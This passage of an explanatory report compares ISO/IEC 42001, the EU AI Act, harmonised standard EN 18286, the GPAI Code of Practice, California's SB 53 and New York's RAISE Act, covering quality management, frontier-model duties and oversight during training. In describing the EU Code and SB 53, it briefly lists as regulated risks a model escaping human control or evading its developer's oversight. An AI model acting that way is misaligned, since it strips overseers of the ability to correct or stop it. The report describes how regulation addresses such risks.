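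| Objective | The organisation meets its own AI objectives | The provider complies with the Act |
| Meaning of risk | The effect of uncertainty, good or bad | The probability and severity of harm |
| Products covered | Those within the scope the company sets | Every high-risk system it provides |
| Leaving things out | It may exclude Annex A controls if it gives reasons | It must address all thirteen points |

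An ISO risk assessment based on the developer's own objective could leave out the risk that an insurer uses the detector's flags to raise premiums. Article 9 requires the provider to consider that risk if the misuse is reasonably foreseeable and threatens patients' rights, and if better design or information could reasonably prevent it.

A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 will have internal audits, trained staff, named responsibilities and a way of correcting failures, and it can use all of these for Article 17. However, following the standard does not give an authority a reason to presume that these measures are enough.

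### From request to presumption of conformity

EU legislators have relied on harmonised standards since 1985. EN 18286 took more than three years to get from the Commission's first request to the Official Journal.

1. **Request.** The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed it. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and set a new deadline of August, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing it updated in October 2026.
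2. **Drafting.** A joint committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC had set up in 2021, wrote the text. Commission officials attended its meetings as observers without a vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.
3. **Consultation and approval.** Under CEN and CENELEC's ordinary procedure, anyone can comment on a finished draft through the national standards bodies, which then vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026.
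4. **Review.** The Commission checks a finished standard against the law and against its own request. It uses a checklist that calls for clear wording, reproducible tests and consistency with EU legislation.
5. **Citation.** The Commission published the reference to EN 18286 in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The European Parliament's briefing also records the publication of the harmonised standard in October.

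Under one item on the Commission's checklist, requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not a company's competence or resources. This suits a standard on the strength of lift cables, but it fits EN 18286 badly because a quality management standard is almost entirely about how a company organises itself. The Commission still cited EN 18286, presumably because Article 17 is also about the organisation.

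Citation gives a provider that follows EN 18286 a presumption of conformity, but the Commission can later remove that presumption. If the European Parliament or a member state objects that a standard falls short, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw its citation.

Article 40, as adopted in 2024, attaches the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which leaves out Article 17 on quality management. The European Commission cited Articles 9 to 15 when it explained the presumption in its revised request, even though the same request called for a standard on Article 17. The Commission and the European Parliament both treat the presumption as extending to quality management. The gap probably matters little in practice, because an authority would struggle to fault a company for following a standard that the Commission had reviewed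 and cited, but a lawyer could use it to dispute the presumption for Article 17.

### What EN 18286 leaves to other standards

The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. European standards bodies normally match clauses of the standard to legal provisions in an annex labelled ZA. EN 18286 supports Article 17, and under the Commission's request, companion standards cover the technical requirements for high-risk systems.

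| Provision of the Act | Subject | Harmonised standard, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Risk management | In development |
| Article 10 | Data | In development |
| Article 12 | Automatic logs | In development |
| Article 13 | Information for users | In development |
| Article 14 | Human oversight in use | In development |
| Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | In development |
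| Article 17 | Quality management | EN 18286, cited |
| Article 43 | Conformity assessment | In development |

Some of these subjects also appear in EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. But a provider that has a procedure for managing data quality still has to establish that its data are good enough.

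The gap causes the most difficulty for risk management. Point (g) of Article 17 makes the Article 9 risk management process part of the quality management system, so a provider can follow EN 18286 and still have no standard for that system's central component. For now, the provider has to use point (e), which requires it to explain how it will meet any requirement that harmonised standards do not cover.

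Providers of Annex III systems have until December 2027 to comply, and the standards bodies have already missed two deadlines. If a finished standard proves inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" under Article 41. In February 2026 it had no plan to do so, but it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. Makers of regulated products may need additional standards, because Regulation 2026/1744 requires the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act with the product laws in Annex I. These are supposed to build on harmonised standards, most of which do not exist yet.

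### Who writes the standards, and who can read them?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, yet a company that follows their standards gains a legal advantage. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants reveal their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests on the committees.

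#### The membership of the committee

National standards bodies appoint the experts on JTC 21. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no official statistics on whom these experts represent. The membership list on the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

The Commission cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check who answered or how they were classified. An independent expert may also be a consultant with industry clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to disclose those clients. A headcount also does not measure who has the time to draft text and attend every meeting.

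Industry is not the only interest represented on the standards committee, JTC 21. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standard-setting, and all four follow the committee's work. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. However, their budgets are modest. The Commission's grants for all their standards work, including AI, average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). According to the Commission, such groups still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a shortage of expertise.

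The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that writing technical specifications takes people who know how to build the systems and that companies are the main users of the result. It rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest but a much weaker one to disclosing them, since an engineer from a large AI company could contribute just as much if their employer were disclosed.

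#### Access to drafts and finished standards

Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the bodies involved in the work. Their code of conduct forbids participants who use information from outside the official minutes to reveal who else attended or whom those people work for. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to tell outsiders about the committee's work, warns that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements.

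In their reply to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry and said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the newsletter, which then had about 500 subscribers. The enquiry is the most important of these because anyone can read a draft and comment on it. But it comes after the committee has settled most of the text, and it does not show which options the committee rejected or who argued against them.

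Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice are relevant to the finished standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and pointed to the Commission's duty to monitor their development. In the second case, the Commission had refused to give two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The court ruled in March 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

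The Commission holds that the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. It added that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from their texts. By the same reasoning, EN 18286 has been part of EU law since October 2026, and anyone can now ask the Commission for a copy. The ruling did not require standards bodies to give their texts away, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 as a paid download.

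#### The Ombudsman's decision

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wanted more than written answers, so in a letter of 30 April she asked for a meeting to explore whether the Commission could legally require more transparency from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that in her decision of 25 November, Anjinho found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

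The European Ombudsman published the announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), two days later. The request is not binding. The Commission and the standards bodies replied in February, so their replies address the original complaint, not the Ombudsman's suggestions.

The complaint about secrecy is stronger than the complaint that nobody supervises the committees. Commission officials attend the meetings, review the drafts and can refuse to cite the result, but the public has to take most of this on trust. Secrecy probably does less damage with EN 18286 than it will with the risk management standard. EN 18286 mostly concerns how a company organises its compliance, while the risk management standard may shape which risks to patients or job applicants count as acceptable, so the public has a stronger claim to know who argued for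 what in its drafting.

The Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012, as Adach (2026) reported in October in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. The proposal gives legislators an opportunity to change the rules.

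## What management duties apply to developers of the most capable models?

A company could build its tumour detector on a general-purpose model, a network that can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The EU AI Act requires that company to have a quality management system, but it doesn't require one of the company that trained the model, unless that developer also sells a high-risk system. Article 17 and EN 18286 cover only high-risk systems, and the Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

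There is no harmonised standard for the most capable models. According to the European Parliament, the European Commission had not requested one as of October 2026 and instead pointed developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. California and New York have also passed laws on the most capable models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act respectively. Under the Code and both state laws, a developer writes down how it will control the risks of its models and must then follow that plan.

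### The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk

The Act places its heaviest duties for models on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could have a significant impact across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

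The experts who led the drafting of the Code's chapter on these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or to consider capabilities as well as computing power.

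Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to:

- evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Article 55 gives little detail on how to fulfil them. The Code's Safety and Security chapter provides that detail in ten commitments.

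#### Who signed the Code?

More than two dozen companies had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

A company that does not sign the code of practice still has the duties in Article 55. It must show the Commission by other adequate means that it fulfils them, without an agreed list of measures to cite. Signing may also make dealings with the Commission easier. *GPAI Code of Practice*, by Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, mentions potentially fewer audits and simpler requests for information.

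The Act lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, but gives a presumption of conformity only to those that follow harmonised standards, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out. A signatory to the Code therefore has a good argument that it complies, but the Commission does not have to presume it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) disagrees, describing compliance with the Code as giving the same presumption that EN 18286 gives, but the European Parliament's researchers reject this reading. The Commission also cannot make the Code binding on everyone, because the 2026 amendment to the Act removed its power to give a code general validity.

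### What signatories commit to

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk. The framework must include the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the safeguards that each level of risk calls for, and the people responsible. It must also list when the company will run lighter checks on a model, including during development, and estimate when the company will have a model that passes the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far.

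The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model. Within five business days, it must also give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. After release, it must review the framework at least once a year to check whether the measures are adequate and whether staff have followed them.

Before release, the company must also put the model through a full risk assessment:

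1. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to privacy or democratic processes.
2. **Analyse them.** The company tests the model, works out how each harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".
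3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** The company applies the criteria in its framework to each risk and to the overall risk.
4. **Mitigate and reassess.** If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and goes through the process again. It could filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or limit access to vetted users.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the fixed list in the first step because its four named risks are mostly traditional AI safety concerns and it barely mentions fundamental rights. Every signatory has to analyse the risk of a cyberattack, but if a company's model discriminated against job applicants across Europe, which might also pose a systemic risk under the Code, the company would have to identify that risk itself.

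#### Who decides what is acceptable?

The company itself must define tiers for each of the four named risks, based on what the model can do, such as how much it helps someone plan a cyberattack. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company must explain why its use of the tiers keeps risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model's abilities or safeguards fail. If it cannot conclude that the risks are acceptable, it must not proceed with development, release or use until it has dealt with them.

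Like ISO/IEC 42001, the Code sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe, but it restricts a company's choices more. Signatories must generally use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research and practice. If other laboratories develop a much better test for dangerous biological knowledge, a signatory cannot keep using an old one just because its own procedures allow it, as it probably could under ISO/IEC 42001.

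#### What the company reports

The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report must include the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must also include test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can look at what the model did instead of relying only on the company's scores. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version with its main reasons.

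The company must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must also update it if something, such as further training that gives the model new abilities, seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risks.

Signatories must file a first report of a serious incident within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, ten if it causes a death, and fifteen if it seriously harms health, property or the environment. The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information.

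### Commitment 8: who is responsible inside the company?

Commitment 8 of the Code is more specific about responsibilities than ISO/IEC 42001. Signatories must define four responsibilities for systemic risk and allocate them across the company, from the board to the teams doing the work. A larger company is presumed to meet this requirement if it adopts the arrangement given in the Code.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who could hold it |
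|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk | A risk or audit committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks from models, and the response to serious incidents | The Head of Research and the Head of Product, with managers under them |
| Risk support and monitoring | Supporting and monitoring that work, including by conducting risk assessments | A Chief Risk Officer |
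| Risk assurance | Giving the board assurance about whether the company's processes are adequate | The Head of Internal Audit, with outside help where appropriate |

Suppose a research team finishes a model that is much better at finding security flaws than the company's last one. The Head of Research owns the risk, and so must make sure the team tests the model and builds safeguards. The Chief Risk Officer's staff assess the risk and monitor whether those safeguards work. The Head of Internal Audit examines whether this whole process was good enough and reports to the board's risk committee. The committee can question the executives about anything that looks wrong, such as an evaluation that the team cut short to meet a release date.

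Under the arrangement in the table, the Chief Risk Officer must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may create systemic risk. This separation matters because the Head of Research has an interest in releasing the model. But the Code does not give the Chief Risk Officer a veto over releases, and both executives could report to a chief executive who wants to release the model quickly. The board committee and the auditor are the main protection against that pressure.

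A company can divide the work differently, but it must then show that its arrangement satisfies the commitment. Smaller companies have simpler options, such as assigning oversight to one board member instead of a committee.

The other two parts of Commitment 8 concern resources and culture. The people with these responsibilities need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a safety team that has to wait for researchers to finish with the company's chips cannot test a model properly before release. Signatories must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code's examples include staff who feel able to challenge decisions, and no retaliation against those who report risks to the authorities.

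#### The Commission's report on Commitment 8

In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret these requirements. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and gives companies a detailed checklist for allocating them. It also gives priorities for putting all three parts of the commitment into practice, drawing on other safety-critical industries. Companies must describe their allocation in their frameworks, so the AI Office can see who holds each responsibility.

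The report interprets the Code through its wording, related law and purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has a practical effect). These principles can conflict. Proportionality supports simple arrangements at a small company, but *effet utile* would seem to count against a company that gives someone the title of Chief Risk Officer without staff or access to test results.

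### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer that uses $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations for pre-training and $2 \times 10^{25}$ for fine-tuning has trained a frontier model, with a total of $1.1 \times 10^{26}$.

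A model trained with $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations is not a frontier model under California law, however capable it is, but the AI Act would presume that it poses systemic risk. Computing power is a poor measure of capability if developers find more efficient ways to train. California's law partly allows for this by requiring the Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

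The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are those with annual revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of affiliated companies. They must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how they approach ten subjects:

- **Standards:** using national and international standards and industry best practice.
- **Assessing models:** thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the use of outside assessors.
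- **Controlling risks:** mitigations, reviews before deployment or extensive internal use, and the security of unreleased models.
- **Responding to change:** incidents, and updates to the framework.
- **Managing the company:** internal governance, and risks from the developer's own use of its models.

The framework covers only "catastrophic risk", which is narrower than the EU's "systemic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A thousand separate cyberattacks costing $5 million each would do $5 billion of damage, but none would reach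 the threshold. Election manipulation would also normally fall outside the definition, but signatories to the EU Code have to consider it.

California requires much less internal governance than Commitment 8 does. The framework must describe practices that ensure its implementation, but the developer does not have to create a board committee or separate its risk officer from its research team.

A developer could explain how it uses ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework, but SB 53 does not name either one or give any legal presumption to companies that follow them. An earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law requires only that the developer's own framework describe its approach to using third parties.

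#### Reports to the public and the state

A large developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic information, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The office keeps these summaries confidential.

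California law requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's parameters itself counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A signatory to the EU Code would have to report a serious breach of this kind within five days, whether or not anyone was hurt.

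### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 brought the Act closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. One amendment replaced the computing-power test for large developers with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

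The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and ten framework subjects as California's SB 53. But it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas SB 53 requires them to describe how they approach it. New York therefore has a stronger basis for objecting to a vague framework.

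Developers have less time to report critical safety incidents in New York than in California. They must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. A developer that prepares for New York's deadline should have little trouble meeting California's.

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement that identifies their main owners and contacts, and to share the cost of administering the law. These developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported.

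The Act is also easier to extend without new legislation. An office within the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement it, including further reporting and publication requirements, such as requiring developers to submit their frameworks. The governor has suggested that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A rule about model design would probably face a stronger legal challenge than one about reporting or publication, which the Act expressly mentions.

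### The three regimes compared

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above $10^{25}$ operations; the Code commits only signatories | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations; most duties require revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
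| What must they write? | Under the Code, a framework and a report on each model | A framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risk assessments | The same, plus a disclosure statement |
| What must they publish? | Summaries, where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | The framework and transparency reports, with limited redactions | The same as in California |
| Who sets the risk limit? | The provider, which must justify it to the AI Office | The developer | The developer |

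The American laws require large developers to publish their whole framework, apart from justified redactions, so the public can see more of it than under the Code. Officials receive more information under the Code, including unredacted frameworks and detailed test results.

### How a company's framework becomes a legal limit

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require thresholds for dangerous capabilities but do not specify them. A large developer must still comply with any number it puts in its framework, and breaking the framework can lead to a civil penalty.

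Suppose a company worries that its model could help novices make biological weapons. It gives volunteers without laboratory training a harmless task that requires similar skills. Its framework calls for stronger safeguards if volunteers who use the model succeed at least twice as often as those who use only a search engine. Of 100 volunteers in each group, 10 succeed with the search engine and 18 with the model. The ratio is 1.8, so the company can release the model without the extra safeguards.

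With groups this small, though, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.7. A signatory to the EU Code would have to allow for that uncertainty in its safety margin, perhaps by adding the safeguards whenever the measured ratio exceeds 1.5. The state laws do not require a margin, but a company that wrote one into its framework would have to apply it.

If the next model scores 2.5 and the company wants to raise its threshold from 2 to 3, both state laws allow the change without official approval, but the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Under the Code, it would have to explain the change in a log and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The company's own procedures determine whether an executive or the board approves it. The Code would also require the company to show that the weaker threshold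 was still state of the art and kept the risk acceptable, and the Commission could disagree.

In California or New York, the company would break the law if it kept the threshold at 2 and released the new model without the safeguards it had promised. It would probably comply if it raised the threshold to 3 before the release and published honest reasons on time.

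## What must people oversee while a model is being trained?

A model's behaviour takes shape during training, but most of the duties described so far apply around release. Coglianese and Crum argue that management-based regulation will require people to take part in training. They wrote in 2024 that in high-risk fields such as medicine, "simply training AI models without human oversight will become impermissible".

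Coglianese and Crum conclude that developers who take management-based rules seriously must pay close attention to training. The rules require developers to control their risks, and many of those risks arise in training. Engineers choose the parts of an ordinary product, but training adjusts a neural network automatically to lower its loss, and its developers may not be able to tell what it has learned. A tumour detector might learn to recognise a mark that one hospital's machine leaves on scans of its sickest patients. Tests will miss the problem if the test scans carry the same mark.

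That is good advice about managing risk. As a prediction about what the rules would require, it holds up only in part.

### What Article 14 requires

Coglianese and Crum relied mainly on Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight. They used a draft from late 2023, under which providers could identify oversight measures and build them into a high-risk system before release, "when technically feasible". They interpreted this to mean that people should help form the model itself.

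The final article kept the word "built", but its opening paragraph makes that reading hard to defend. The current wording, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The European Commission's original 2021 proposal contained the same limit.

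The provider therefore builds in tools for overseeing the system when it is in use. For the tumour detector, these might be a display that helps the radiologist interpret a flag, a way to overrule the program, and a stop button. A company could train the detector without consulting any radiologists and still comply with Article 14, as long as the radiologists who use it can understand its output, disregard it and halt the program.

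The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, takes the same approach. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, has headings on continuous monitoring, alerts, overriding or reversing an output, and moving a system to a safe state, but none on training a model. One heading covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Coglianese and Crum's argument is strongest in these cases, because when a system acts too fast for anyone to intervene, people have to influence its behaviour beforehand.

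### What remains of the argument

Article 10, on data, gives them better support. It requires providers to develop high-risk systems on data sets that meet certain quality criteria. The provider needs practices for:

- design choices, and the assumptions about what the data measure
- the collection and origin of the data
- labelling, cleaning and other preparation
- finding possible biases and reducing them
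- identifying gaps in the data and deciding how to fill them.

The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system, to the extent its purpose requires. A provider that trained its detector on scans from one make of scanner would struggle to justify selling it to hospitals that use several.

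Somebody has to make these decisions and be able to explain them later. Article 10 does not specify who, or how much that person should know about tumours.

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company that trains a detector on badly labelled scans and then abandons the project has not breached Article 10, but if it sells the detector, it must be able to show that the data were good enough. Article 10 therefore gives an authority no basis for intervening while the company is still training an unreleased detector. A sensible provider will still supervise its data from the beginning, because it is hard to work out two years later why someone threw out 4,000 blurred scans.

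So the claim holds in a narrower form. A provider of a high-risk system will find it very hard to demonstrate compliance unless people made certain decisions during development and recorded them. Coglianese and Crum also suggested that good records of human guidance might earn a developer faster approval or exemptions from other requirements, but Articles 9 to 15 of the Act provide for neither.

### Sign-off, checks and expert input

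"Human oversight of training" can refer to quite different activities. A manager might approve a run after reading a two-page summary. An engineer might notice halfway through that the miss rate on one make of scanner is rising, and trace the problem to mislabelled scans. Radiologists might outline tumours on thousands of scans so that the network learns from their judgement about where to look.

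Coglianese and Crum call the radiologists' contribution "human-guided training", which directly changes what the network learns. The engineer's check changes what it learns only if someone acts on the result. The manager's approval may not change it at all, but the manager is often the only one of them who can delay a product by a month.

A rule can require checks, sign-off or expert input without requiring the others. The instruments that apply to AI developers mostly require checks and less often sign-off. None appears to require expert input that shapes what a model learns. Article 10 comes closest because it covers labelling, but a provider could comply by having medical students or another program label the scans, if the labels were accurate enough.

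### Requirements at each stage

The table below compares six points at which people could intervene. Under ISO/IEC 42001, "control" means an entry in Annex A, which a developer can exclude if it gives a reason. The EN 18286 column follows CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, and the published edition may differ. The drafts prEN 18228 on risk management (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and prEN 18229-1 on logging (CEN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) share a column.

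| Stage | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act, high-risk systems | EN 18286 (draft) | prEN 18228 and prEN 18229-1 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting data | Controls on quality, origin and preparation | Required by Article 10 | Required: data procedures | General risk process applies | Optional: filtering is one possible safeguard |
| Setting objectives | Control: document the design | Required: record what the system optimises for | Required: verifiable system requirements | Required: criteria for acceptable risk | Required: describe how the model should behave |
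| Starting a run | Recommended: sign-offs at various stages | Absent | Absent | No separate step | No approval step |
| Evaluating midway | Control: define tests; timing left open | Required "as appropriate" | Required: provider sets the frequency | Testing, and the ability to log events | Required: lighter checks at points the company sets |
| Making changes | Required: reassess significant changes | Required: procedures for modifications | Required, chiefly for changes after release | General risk process applies | Required: update the Model Report if its reasoning no longer holds |
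| Releasing | Control: meet "appropriate requirements" | Required: test against preset thresholds | Required: complete validation | Evaluation of overall remaining risk | Required: full risk assessment |

#### Data

The rules on data are the most detailed. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 recommends rules about which data developers may use, which suppliers they may buy from and how to label the data.

Many companies pay contractors to label their data, and some pay another firm to train the network. The draft of EN 18286 requires a provider to set criteria for choosing these suppliers, monitor them, and keep what they supply within the control of its own quality management system. The provider therefore has to answer for bad labels even when a contractor produced them.

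The Code of Practice has nothing comparable to Article 10, probably in part because Article 10 measures data against the system's intended purpose. Developers can ask whether a set of scans represents the patients a hospital will see, but it is much less clear what the training text of a general-purpose language model should represent, when its users may want help with tax returns, poetry or chemistry.

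#### Objectives

Engineers set part of the tumour detector's objective when they choose $w$, the weight on missed tumours. Annex IV of the AI Act requires the provider's technical documentation to cover the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the system is designed to optimise for. A provider that set $w = 5$ should therefore record that it accepted more false alarms to miss fewer tumours, although no particular person has to approve that choice.

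The draft of EN 18286 requires the provider to turn its legal duties into system requirements that are complete, unambiguous and verifiable. One such requirement might be "Miss no more than 5 per cent of tumours". But this does not determine the weight, because engineers could meet the requirement with several values of $w$ and different thresholds for raising a flag.

The draft also lets the provider review and approve these requirements at any time before it releases the system, which could be long after training. A team could train a detector, find that it misses 9 per cent of tumours, and then approve a requirement that it miss no more than 10 per cent. This would defeat the requirements' purpose, which is to guide design and development. Article 9 limits this practice somewhat, because the provider must set its thresholds before the tests that count towards compliance.

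The draft standard prEN 18228 requires the provider to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The Code requires a signatory to describe in its Model Report how it intends the model to behave, though neither document specifies what a developer should train for.

#### The start of a run

None of these instruments requires anyone to approve the start of training. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest, by recommending that developers decide which approvals they need at various stages. A company could require sign-off before starting a large training run. The internal reviews in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to deployment and extensive internal use of a model, both of which come later.

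Developers of the largest models do have a duty to notify. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to tell the Commission within two weeks of a model's meeting the $10^{25}$-operation threshold, or of learning that it will. Suppose a company plans a run of $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations on a cluster that performs $10^{19}$ useful operations a second. The run will take about 58 days and cross the threshold after

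$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{19}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

The company knows this from its own plan, so the two weeks can begin before the training run does, but the company does not have to wait for an answer.

The missing approval step makes sense for the tumour detector. European product law protects people from products on the market, and a half-trained detector on a company's server can't misdiagnose anyone. Requiring approval for every run would also be a nuisance, since engineers may train dozens of versions and discard most of them.

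This reasoning is weaker for the most capable models. Before release, someone could steal the parameters, or the company's own staff could use the model internally. These risks exist as soon as the model has the relevant abilities, so a rule that applies only at release comes too late to address them.

#### Evaluation during training

Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems "as appropriate, at any time throughout the development process", and in any event before release. "As appropriate" could allow providers to skip the earlier tests, although Article 17 requires procedures for testing during development.

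The draft of EN 18286 is firmer and requires the provider to validate the system both during and after development, set numerical limits or other measures for accepting the results, and evaluate risk in light of them. The provider chooses how often to validate, so if training takes 100 hours, one validation after 50 hours and another at the end would seem to be enough, even if a serious fault appeared at hour 51.

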